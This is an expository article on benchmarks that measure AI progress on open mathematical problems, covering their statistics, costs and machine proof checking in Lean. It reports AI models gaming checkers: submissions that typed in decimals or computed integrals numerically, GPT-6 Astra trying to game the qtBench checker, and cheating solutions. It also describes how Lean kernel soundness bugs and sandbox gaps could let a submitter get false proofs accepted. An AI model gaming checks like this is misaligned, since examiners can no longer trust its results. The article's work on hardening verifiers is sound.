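*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a list of such problems. It had 101 problems when Adamczewski and Bloom described it and now has 113. Ten already have solutions and are used for calibration. The other 103 are of three kinds: find an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, improve on the best published construction, or find an object that nobody has found, such as three pairwise orthogonal 10 × 10 Latin squares.

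One of the formula problems concerns an integral from physics with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

Agreement to many digits is strong evidence for a formula because accidental matches are so rare. Suppose someone tries a billion formulas with values scattered evenly between 0 and 10. About a thousand would agree with a given number to five decimal places, but almost certainly none would agree to twenty. Wang and colleagues therefore show the model only a few digits and test its answer against up to twenty. They still treat a formula that passes as a conjecture until someone proves it.

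A model can also cheat by submitting code that computes the integral numerically or by typing in the decimal. Either can match all the digits, but neither is an exact formula. Wang and colleagues use a second language model to screen for this. In one setup, it rejected 50 submissions from GPT-5.6 Sol that had passed the numerical test. The best score on the list was 13, so the results would have been badly wrong without the screen.

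GPT-5.6 Sol achieved that best score at its maximum setting, solving 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of those 13 were calibration problems, so the relevant figure for open problems is 6 out of 103, or 5.8%. All six solved open problems were in the lower two of three difficulty levels.

#### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems has a higher bar for importance. Mathematicians propose the problems from their own fields, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts them into four tiers:

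- Moderately interesting: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were at this level.
- Major advance: the median person in a broad area such as number theory would take note.
- Breakthrough: the median mathematician in any area would want to know about it.

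Each problem has its own checking program, or verifier. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Checking all 222,778 pairs of rows takes about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in moments. There are 2 to the power 446,224 possible grids, too many to try them all.

Other verifiers have been much harder to get right. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) records that when the list grew to 50 problems in July 2026, Epoch withdrew two others because their verifiers would not reliably recognise correct solutions. One asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once, and Epoch had used it as the example of a breakthrough six months earlier. Epoch later removed another problem because the object it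 asked for might exist only at sizes too large for the verifier.

The object may also not exist. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the 50 problems have no solution that its programs could accept, but nobody knows which ones. A perfect mathematician would therefore solve only 30 to 45 of them.

Epoch runs each new leading model four times on every problem but doesn't give models percentage scores. It retires a problem once anyone publishes a solution, because later models could look it up. The list can therefore show that AI has reached a given tier, but it can't rank the models. In August 2026, Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving the Hadamard matrix problem, after an Anthropic researcher reported that three people and Claude had found one. It counted another prominent problem, about the symmetry group M₂₃, as solved by people because it couldn't separate the human and AI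 contributions. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

If the designers of such a list remove a problem after AI solves it, readers can't easily tell whether they are correcting a mistake or moving the goalposts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first problem that AI solved, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but could not prove. Brian had placed it in the lowest tier. Epoch had rated problems conservatively because, it wrote, downgrading one after a solution would be disappointing. It later removed this problem from the benchmark as not notable enough, which may have been the right decision.

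In *FrontierMath*, its January announcement of the pilot version, Epoch AI stated some of its reservations in advance. A solution would count for less if it followed largely from an existing result, or if a company had found the object through a month of conventional search on a supercomputer. Epoch also warned that AI might be unusually good at problems with checkable answers, in which case success would be weaker evidence of ability in the rest of mathematics.

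Reporting is still a weak point. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though only OpenAI has done so to date. The conditions of sale require buyers to tell Epoch about any success, so a company that tested its model on all 50 problems and solved one would have to report only that one. In June Epoch also stopped displaying failed attempts on its website. The public can therefore see every problem on the list, but not how many attempts have been made.

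#### When the right numbers are not a solution

In some fields, matching the data perfectly is not enough to solve a problem. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench, a benchmark of 29 such open problems. Each problem comes with polynomials and a family of objects, and the solver must find a natural rule that connects them.

A small solved case shows the difficulty. Five staircase paths run from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite corner without crossing the diagonal. To match the polynomial 1 + 2q + q² + q³, a rule must give one path the value 0, two paths the value 1, one path the value 2 and one path the value 3. Counting the whole squares between each path and the diagonal does this, and it works for grids of every size. But a program could also assign the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 to the paths in any order, which would produce the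 right polynomial without revealing anything about the paths.

Cainelli and colleagues limit the length of the submitted program, run it on the objects in shuffled order and have a language model look for cheating. They then want an expert to read it. They gave GPT-6 Astra two hours on each problem, and no submission passed both the checking program and the language model. When Astra judged a problem too hard, it often stopped working on it and tried to game the checker.

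OpenAI then ran its internal models on the same list and proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of them genuine and say that at least 4 rely on some form of cheating. Solving 10 of 29 problems is impressive if the result holds up, but outsiders can't reproduce those runs. The gap between 0 and 10 could come from a better model, a better setup or a much larger budget.

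### Conjectures to prove or disprove

The solution to most open problems isn't an object. Two of the Erdős conjectures that Astra resolved show why a formal proof can settle questions that a verifier can't.

Problem 1 is about sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has 16 different subset sums, but its largest member is 7 rather than 8. Erdős asked in 1931 whether N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. No single set can disprove this, because one could always choose a smaller fraction. Astra proved that for every fraction, however small, there are sets for which N is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ. Its proof doesn't give the size of those sets, so a verifier would have had nothing to test.

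Problem 74 is about infinite networks that are almost two-colourable, meaning that after a few links are removed from any finite piece, its points can be coloured with two colours so that linked points differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few removals are allowed. Astra proved that if the allowed number of removals grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. No example of the suspected kind exists in that case, so a verifier that could only check examples would not have settled the problem.

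A trial can accept a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so that a disproof also counts. Mathlib must already have the definitions needed to state the conjecture, and the solver must formalize the proof. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, its proof took 18 pages, but a later formalization took 1.2 million lines because it had to rebuild a deep result that Mathlib lacked, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model that can find a proof but can't formalize it within its budget scores zero, so these tests probably understate mathematical ability.

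There is also no partial credit. Suppose a model proves that a conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians would often treat that as settling the question for now, since nobody expects to prove Collatz soon, but the model would still score zero.

#### AlphaProof Nexus and OEIS Open

Google DeepMind ran an early large trial of this type with its AlphaProof Nexus system. The system keeps a population of draft Lean proofs with gaps in them. Copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro pick a draft, change it and read Lean's error messages. They can also pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, a specialised prover. Other models rank the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and higher-ranked drafts are more likely to serve as starting points. The search ends when a draft has no gaps left.

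Its developers ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had formalized by then, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. The nine statements came from seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same question. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For two of the other three, the main problem remains open.

The same developers also took 2,649 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work to which anyone can submit sequences. They had Gemini select and formalize 500 that were interesting, not famous and suited to automated proving. They dropped eight for technical reasons. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%.

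Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose models with a much simpler agent. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Adamczewski argues that this supports giving a model simple tools and letting it decide how to use them. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent, because models were improving quickly in 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus.

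Adamczewski also ran a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200. Scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 43%. Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, raising the limit from $50 to $200 should add about six points. The rise from 30% to 44% is larger, but the extra spending accounts for only part of it, because the model was different and the sample was smaller.

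If the pattern continued, raising the limit to $2,000 would increase the score from 44% to about 54%. The 56 conjectures still open would cost up to $1,800 more each, or about $100,000 in total, to resolve ten more. That is up to $10,000 per resolution, for conjectures that may interest very few people.

These problems resemble the neglected ones in the previous section's model. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside references for 47%. A 44% success rate on this list is good evidence that current models can prove new theorems cheaply and without help, but weak evidence that they can prove theorems that experts have tried and failed to prove.

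#### FrontierMath Erdős

To fill that gap, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 problems then open on his website. He required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Google DeepMind's library already had Lean statements for 50 of them. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. GPT-6 Astra scored 2 and the other four models scored 0, which is very different from the results on OEIS Open. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of OEIS Open with $200 per problem, but none of FrontierMath Erdős with $300 per problem. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the problems.

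The way Bloom chose the list affects the scores in at least three ways.

First, he made the selection in August 2026, after a year in which many people had tried AI on the problems on his site. Problems that earlier models had solved were no longer open, so they couldn't be on the list. Bloom estimated that AI had already solved three to five problems of this calibre. A list from early 2025 would probably have included some of them, and the models that solved them would have scored higher. The late date also puts Astra at a disadvantage, because an early version of it had solved two famous Erdős problems before he made the selection.

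Second, the conjectures are not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and one new idea might settle several of them. Three others are the statements that the plane needs exactly 5, exactly 6 or exactly 7 colours if points at distance 1 must have different colours. Proving any one of these disproves the other two. A model that did so could score 3 out of 68 for one discovery, more than Astra scored.

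Third, the list reflects one person's taste, as Bloom says himself. But he committed to it before seeing any results, which matters more than whether another expert would have chosen the same problems.

People have since made fast progress on the list, mostly with AI. According to Epoch AI, people had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The 17 include solutions from anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts, so they don't amount to a benchmark score of 25%. But they show that by October AI could solve many of the problems that five models had failed to solve in August. None of the models that Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so the new solutions had probably not yet affected their scores.

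### What a small number of successes can show

Astra's score of 2 out of 68 is 2.9%, but a lucky or unlucky choice of problems could easily have changed it. Suppose Astra has a fixed chance p of resolving any problem of this kind. The standard exact method finds the values of p for which a result of 2 would not be too surprising. The lower limit is the p at which two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

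1 − (1 − p)⁶⁸ − 68p(1 − p)⁶⁷ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.36%.

The upper limit is the p at which two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁸ + 68p(1 − p)⁶⁷ + 2,278p²(1 − p)⁶⁶ = 0.025, which gives p = 10.2%.

So the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%.

For the four models that scored zero, the results give only an upper bound on the success rate. A model with success rate p fails all 68 times with probability (1 − p)⁶⁸, which is 5% when p is 4.3%, so the 95% upper bound is 4.3%. These models could therefore have a true success rate of 3%, which is what Astra scored, because a model with that rate would score zero about 13% of the time.

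The same method gives these ranges for the other trials, with one-sided upper bounds for the scores of zero:

| Trial | Resolved | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 4.8% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | 44 of 492 | 9% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS Open, $50 | 147 of 492 | 30% | 26% to 34% |
| Claude Fable 5, OEIS Open subset, $200 | 44 of 100 | 44% | 34% to 54% |
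| GPT-5.6 Sol, HorizonMath, open problems only | 6 of 103 | 6% | 2% to 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős, $300 | 2 of 68 | 3% | 0.4% to 10% |
| Each of four other models, FrontierMath Erdős, $300 | 0 of 68 | 0% | up to 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, qtBench, two hours | 0 of 29 | 0% | up to 10% |

The ranges are calculated as if each list were a random sample of similar problems. Because the hand-picked lists are not random samples, the real uncertainty about similar problems is larger than the ranges show.

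The benchmark run alone is weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four models. If all five were equally good and each of the two solved problems went to one of them at random, the same model would get both one time in five. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra six times on problem 74 and four times on problem 126, and it succeeded in all ten runs, each for less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. If each attempt had a one-in-two chance of success, all eight would fail only one time in 256. So Astra seems to be better, at least on these two problems.

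Repeated attempts also show that a single failure is weak evidence that Astra can't solve a problem. Astra proved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. If its chance of solving such a problem is one in three, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra on 56 of the unsolved problems two to five times each, 172 attempts in total, without success. Astra may still have been able to solve some of them within the budgets they allowed.

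A longer list would help, but an examiner would need roughly 760 problems per model to reliably tell a model that solves 3% of hard problems from one that solves 1%, if each model got a separate random list. Bloom's website had only 652 open problems. Giving both models the same problems reduces the number needed.

### What a resolution costs

Reports of cost usually cover successful runs only. On OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of about $10 on each conjecture that it resolved. But someone who wants a theorem also has to pay for the attempts that fail, because nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. If a fraction r of attempts succeed, the full cost of one resolution is

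cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − r)/r.

With 147 successes at $10 each and 345 failures at up to $50 each, the full cost per success is as much as $127, nearly thirteen times the advertised figure. Counting failures can also change which model looks cheapest. GPT-5.5's successes cost $6 each, against $10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but it succeeded less often, so its full cost per success was up to about $148.

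When success is rare, failed attempts account for almost all of the cost. In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run, Astra failed 33 times for each success, so a resolution cost about $10,000 in total, even though each successful attempt cost less than $250.

Even that figure is somewhat artificial. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time, so Adamczewski and Bloom's software used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run, at a cost of $405, but the researchers fairly left that out of the score because it was over the limit. If all 65 other attempts went to the limit, the whole run cost between $36,000 and $38,000. That is about $18,500 for each of the two official resolutions, or about $12,400 each if the disproof of problem 1 is included.

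They then spent far more on further attempts. The five conjectures that Astra resolved at least once took over $220,000 of computing, or $44,000 each. The 14 successful runs cost $4,566 in total, about 2% of that. A company that published only those runs could truthfully say that its model resolves important Erdős problems for about $330 each.

OpenAI's August figure of about $2,000 for ten results is of this kind. For the October release, *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution found. If the runs on the other 3,600 or so problems took as long as the successful ones, the total was about 32 hours per solved problem, roughly ten times the reported average. Failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, so the total could be higher. That may still be a small amount of computing for a result that experts wanted.

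### Adding people to the trial

The trials above compare AI models with one another. Adamczewski and Bloom tested only models, and the "human baseline" on Wang and colleagues' chart consists of the ten calibration problems that people had already solved. So none of these scores shows that a model is better than an expert working on the same problems under the same limits.

For its pilot, Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed problems to guess how long the person best suited to each problem would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of solving it. The shortest answer was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. The contributors warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. Giving each of the 68 Erdős conjectures a year of one expert's time would take 68 years of expert time and, if the guesses are even roughly right, might produce only a handful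 of solutions.

An easier option is to fix a list of problems and record who solves each one. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath Erdős, listing every solution whether or not AI was involved. Something similar happened by accident with qtBench, when new papers settled 2 of its 29 problems while Cainelli and colleagues were still writing. But such a record doesn't show how much effort people put in. Three people or thirty may have worked on the problems in a given month, and some of them probably used AI.

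A proper trial is more realistic with easier problems. Suppose a model resolves 44% of problems like those in OEIS Open and experts would resolve 20%, given a week per problem. An examiner would need about 55 problems per side, or roughly a year of expert time, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers would have to draw the problems at random, exclude anyone who had worked on them before and pay the experts properly. They would also have to have someone formalize the experts' proofs or let both sides write in ordinary language, since otherwise the trial would partly measure skill with Lean. Even a clear win for the model would apply only to obscure conjectures about integer sequences. Extending the comparison to problems that experts care about would take far more expert time, because people solve those so rarely.

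## Checking a proof by machine

In trials such as OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős, a program decides whether a submission counts, usually before any mathematician has read it. This makes it practical to mark thousands of attempts, but the program may accept a faulty proof, or a sound proof that answers a different question from the one mathematicians asked. In the summer of 2026 several people got Lean to accept faulty proofs, and its developers quickly fixed it. A misread question is harder to catch, because no program has access to what the person who posed it meant.

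### From a text file to a verdict

A very small theorem is enough to follow what happens to a submitted proof. It states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true, and `h` is the name of the assumption:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

Lean reads the text and runs the commands after `by`. The command `constructor` splits the goal into two parts, q and p, and the two `exact` lines fill them with the second and first halves of `h`. From this Lean builds a proof term, the explicit record that goes to the kernel:

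```lean
fun p q h => And.intro h.2 h.1
```

The kernel works through the term piece by piece:

1. `h` proves p ∧ q, because the theorem assumes it.
2. So `h.2` proves q, and `h.1` proves p.
3. `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof that both hold, which here gives a proof of q ∧ p.
4. The theorem claims q ∧ p, so the kernel accepts it.

If a faulty command had produced `And.intro h.1 h.2`, the kernel would have derived p ∧ q and rejected the file because that isn't the claimed statement. Research proofs have far more steps, and some steps also require the kernel to compute, for example to confirm that 2 + 2 equals 4.

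The next step is to check which axioms the proof uses. The command `#print axioms swap` shows that this theorem uses none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` treats equivalent objects as equal once they are grouped into classes, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection.

The list of axioms matters because a Lean user can write `sorry` in place of a proof and come back to it later. Lean then assumes the statement, using an extra axiom called `sorryAx`. The editor shows double check marks beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, these marks appear even if an earlier lemma contains a `sorry`. Someone could therefore use `sorry` as the proof of a lemma that implies the Riemann hypothesis, derive the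 hypothesis from it and get the check marks, but `sorryAx` would appear in the list of axioms.

### Trusting a small program

In relying on its kernel, Lean follows the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that a proof assistant should write out proofs that a small, separate program can check. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began work in 1967 on Automath, one of the first proof checkers.

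A small kernel is also easier for other people to rewrite from scratch. The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction* lists an "independently-implementable" kernel among the project's goals, and people have written their own. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean kernels, listed 36 entries, in languages that include Rust, Haskell and COBOL. It runs each one on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel, rejected all 97. Another twelve accepted none but reached no verdict on some. The other nine accepted at least one invalid proof.

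If two kernels each accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would accept the same faulty proof only one time in a million. That figure depends on the reasons being unrelated, and they may not be. Several of the 36 entries are variants of one another, and a programmer who copies the official kernel's method may copy its mistakes.

Another approach is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean, so people can prove theorems about it in Lean. The proof of correctness covers only parts of the kernel, but the work has already exposed a soundness bug, a mistake that lets a false statement pass as proved.

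### When the submitter may cheat

The Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the checker. It puts unreviewed AI proofs in the malicious group. This is sensible because an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something is searching for anything that passes, valid or not, as GPT-6 Astra's attempts to game the qtBench checker showed.

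A checker that can withstand this has to guarantee five things:

- The submission proves the examiner's statement and not a similar one, for example with n > 3 where the question had n > 2.
- Every definition behind the statement is the examiner's. If a submitter could redefine "prime", the twin prime conjecture might become easy.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond the permitted three. This excludes both `sorry` and a new axiom that assumes the conjecture.
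- The whole proof goes through a fresh kernel. Lean files can contain programs that add theorems without checking them, so the checker can't rely on an earlier run.
- The submitter's code never runs where it could alter the verdict. Compiling a Lean file can execute any code in it, including code that edits other files.

Adamczewski and Bloom used a tool called Comparator for this. The organisation that develops Lean, the Lean FRO, built it with feedback from the organisers of a series of AI mathematics competitions. The examiner writes a challenge file that contains the statement with a `sorry` where the proof should be, and the submitter supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the tool then takes these steps:

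1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code inside can change.
2. It exports the results to a plain data format.
3. It compares the two statements and every definition they depend on.
4. It checks the axioms against the examiner's list.
5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the examiner asks for it, through the independent kernel Nanoda.

Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, has resisted adding options to it. He wrote to a user that it should answer yes or no so that "it is perfectly clear what that yes or no means" (Böving and Olšák, 2026).

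For FrontierMath Erdős, the agent worked in one container, an isolated environment with no network access, and Comparator ran in another. Only the text of the submission passed between them, so corrupting the agent's copy of Lean or Mathlib would not affect the score.

SafeVerify is an older tool for the same job. AlphaProof Nexus's developers used it, as did Adamczewski for OEIS Open. It takes two compiled files, the examiner's target and the submission, and checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same statement. It also replays the proofs and permits only the three standard axioms. SafeVerify reads the compiled files directly, which Comparator's developers avoid because a cleverly corrupted file might compromise the program that loads it. Adamczewski reduced the risk by compiling each submission in one container and running SafeVerify in another.

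Both tools still require some trust. An examiner who uses Comparator relies on the kernel, Comparator's own code, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox has had at least one known weakness, which the recommended command works around.

#### Questions with a blank to fill in

Comparator is much less useful if the submitter has to supply part of the statement. In an example from its documentation, the examiner asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X, where the submitter chooses X, and expects X to be "true" or "false". The submitter can instead define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the kernel accepts the proof because the equivalence is trivially correct. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for every challenge of this kind.

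When a question asks for a value, a submitter who can write any expression for the answer can just restate the question. For the plane-colouring problem on the FrontierMath Erdős list, that answer would be "the number of colours the plane needs". Adamczewski and Bloom prevented this by splitting the problem into three conjectures, one for each possible answer, so that submitters have no value to fill in. This method only works if someone has already narrowed the answer to a short list.

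### Soundness bugs in Lean's kernel

People usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone who can prove it can prove any conjecture and its negation. A system that found such a bug could get a perfect score in a trial that accepts a proof of either.

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a program could exploit this bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, so the bug didn't affect proofs checked with Comparator.

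On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

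The bug affected definitions of new types of object, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. While processing some of these definitions, the kernel discarded an argument before checking it. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source text does check that argument, so only a file that passed its definition straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that such a file could also get past Comparator.

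Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of Nanoda. Nanoda did check the discarded argument, but that version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the developers had already fixed. The bug made Nanoda wrongly accept the argument, so one file got past both kernels. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

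In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more, which he had found with the company's internal models. The table compares these with the Collatz bug, using the accounts in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) and in the developers' postmortem:

| Bug in Lean | Fixed | Did Nanoda stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unchecked argument in some type definitions (the Collatz file) | 28 July | Yes, if up to date |
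| A store of earlier comparisons, which made an answer depend on the order of the questions | 21 August | Yes |
| A missing check on whether an expression is a statement | 21 August | No |
| A counter that overflowed on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | 21 August | Yes |

Even an up-to-date Nanoda would have accepted one of the four. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean does not have that bug, but it did share the Collatz bug, because its code for such definitions was ported from the official kernel. An examiner with a lot at stake should use both Nanoda and Lean4Lean.

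The one-in-a-million calculation therefore holds for honest mistakes but not for a determined search. A model that can run two kernels can look for an input that defeats both, and Kumar's file shows that such inputs can exist. But an ordinary Lean file would not have triggered any of these four bugs, so they give no reason to doubt Mathlib or the proofs people have written in Lean.

The developers responded by making the kernel check its own work more often. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists several changes. For example, the kernel now verifies the rules it generates for each new type of object and refuses to compute with numbers above a size limit. The developers also promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. Examiners can keep every accepted file and check it again after each fix. Even rechecking all of Mathlib takes the official kernel only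 about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest alternative takes about one minute.

### From 147 resolutions to 144

Adamczewski did something like this for OEIS Open. He ran all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through Comparator as well as SafeVerify, which had accepted 147 of them. Comparator did not confirm the submissions for five conjectures because their Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of resources. The total became 147 − 5 + 2 = 144, which lowered the score from 30% to 29%.

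Seven verdicts changed, although the net change was small. Five changed because of the statements the examiners had supplied and two because of a limit on the checker. None changed because of a hole in the model's reasoning, so a rejected file doesn't always contain a bad proof. Adamczewski could do the re-check because he had all the files. For AlphaProof Nexus's results on the same conjectures, he found that the developers had reported 44 resolutions but released only 38 proofs, so outsiders can't repeat the check on the other six.

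### Whether the statement is the right one

To find out what the claimed 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis proves, a reader needs only the final statement and the definitions behind it, provided that the kernels are right about the rest. A formalization of the unit distance disproof, hosted on Reservoir, makes this explicit. Readers check that one short file states the theorem correctly, and Comparator checks everything else. The readers' check is difficult because even a short formal statement can look right when it is wrong.

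#### Erdős problem 1

Erdős was 18 when he posed this problem, which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small N can be if a set of n whole numbers between 1 and N has a different sum for every subset.

A counting argument gives a first lower bound on N. The 2ⁿ subsets have sums between 0 and nN. If these sums are all different, 2ⁿ can't exceed nN + 1, so N must be at least (2ⁿ − 1)/n. Erdős and Leo Moser later improved this bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n.

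In the other direction, the powers of two give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} does better, with N = 7 instead of 8. Doubling each member and adding the number 1 to the set gives {1, 6, 10, 12, 14}, with N = 14 instead of 16. Its sums also all differ, because the doubled members have different even sums and including the 1 makes a sum odd. Repeating this step gives a set for every larger n with N equal to 7/16 of 2ⁿ, compared with 1/2 of 2ⁿ for the powers of two.

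This is why Erdős included a constant when he conjectured that N is always at least c times 2ⁿ for some fixed c above 0. Before GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture, Tom Bohman had brought N/2ⁿ down to about 0.22 for large n.

One way to write Erdős's conjecture in Lean is:

```lean
def DistinctSums (A : Finset ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ S ⊆ A, ∀ T ⊆ A, S.sum id = T.sum id → S = T

def Problem1 : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, 0 < c ∧ ∀ (N : ℕ) (A : Finset ℕ),
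    N ≠ 0 → A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N → DistinctSums A →
      c * 2 ^ A.card ≤ N
```

The first definition requires any two subsets S and T with the same sum to be the same subset. The second requires a single positive real number c to work for every N and every set A of numbers from 1 to N. `A.card` is the size of A.

Small changes to this text ruin it:

| Change to the statement | What happens |
|---|---|
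| None | Open from 1931 until Astra disproved it in 2026 |
| Replace c with 1/2 | False, because of {3, 5, 6, 7} |
| Make c a whole number | False, because of {1}, for which N = 1 and 2ⁿ = 2 |
| Leave out `N ≠ 0` | False, because of the empty set with N = 0 |
| Choose c after N and A | True, because c = N/2ⁿ always works |

Dropping the constant from the formal statement makes a problem that stood for 95 years easy. Forgetting to exclude the empty set does the same, and is an easier mistake to make because mathematicians writing for each other seldom exclude it explicitly. Since the original conjecture is also false, a two-line disproof based on the empty set and Astra's disproof, which took 27 hours, would both have been accepted by the kernel and listed in a table as "problem 1, disproved".

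Some differences from the original question are harmless. For example, letting A include 0 makes no difference here, because the empty set and {0} have the same sum, so the definition of distinct sums already excludes 0. A reviewer has to work out which differences matter, and a word-by-word comparison won't show that.

#### Erdős problem 741

Sometimes the original question is itself ambiguous. Part of Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which means the proportion of whole numbers that belong to a set. For the even numbers, this proportion approaches 1/2 as the range grows. For the numbers with an odd number of digits, it never settles. They make up about 91% of the whole numbers from 1 to 999, 9% of those up to 9,999, and 91% of those up to 99,999. This set has an upper density of 10/11 and a lower density of 1/11, but no density in the exact sense.

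AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement in Erdős Problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density, but it is still open for lower density. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved, which seems reasonable, but someone who had formalized only one of the three readings would have reported "false", "true" or "open" with equal confidence, depending on which one they chose. All three are faithful translations of the problem, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which one Erdős meant. Bloom had to make similar choices for several problems on his list, and he usually chose the hardest reading.

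A change of meaning can make the result stronger. For Erdős problem 26, AlphaProof Nexus disproved a weaker statement than the original. If the original implies the weaker statement, disproving the weaker one disproves both. Proving a statement stronger than the conjecture also proves the conjecture. Proving a weaker statement, or disproving a stronger one, leaves the conjecture open.

### How often translation changes the meaning

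A language model translated OEIS conjectures into Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of them. People reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest error rate. If 6.6% of such statements were misformalized, a sample of 44 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. Adamczewski, who used the same statements without reviewing them further, thinks at least some are probably wrong.

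These conjectures are also relatively easy to state correctly in Lean. They mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so their formal statements are short and depend on few definitions. A statement about curved spaces or solutions of differential equations may depend on a long chain of definitions in Mathlib, and an error anywhere in the chain can change what the statement means.

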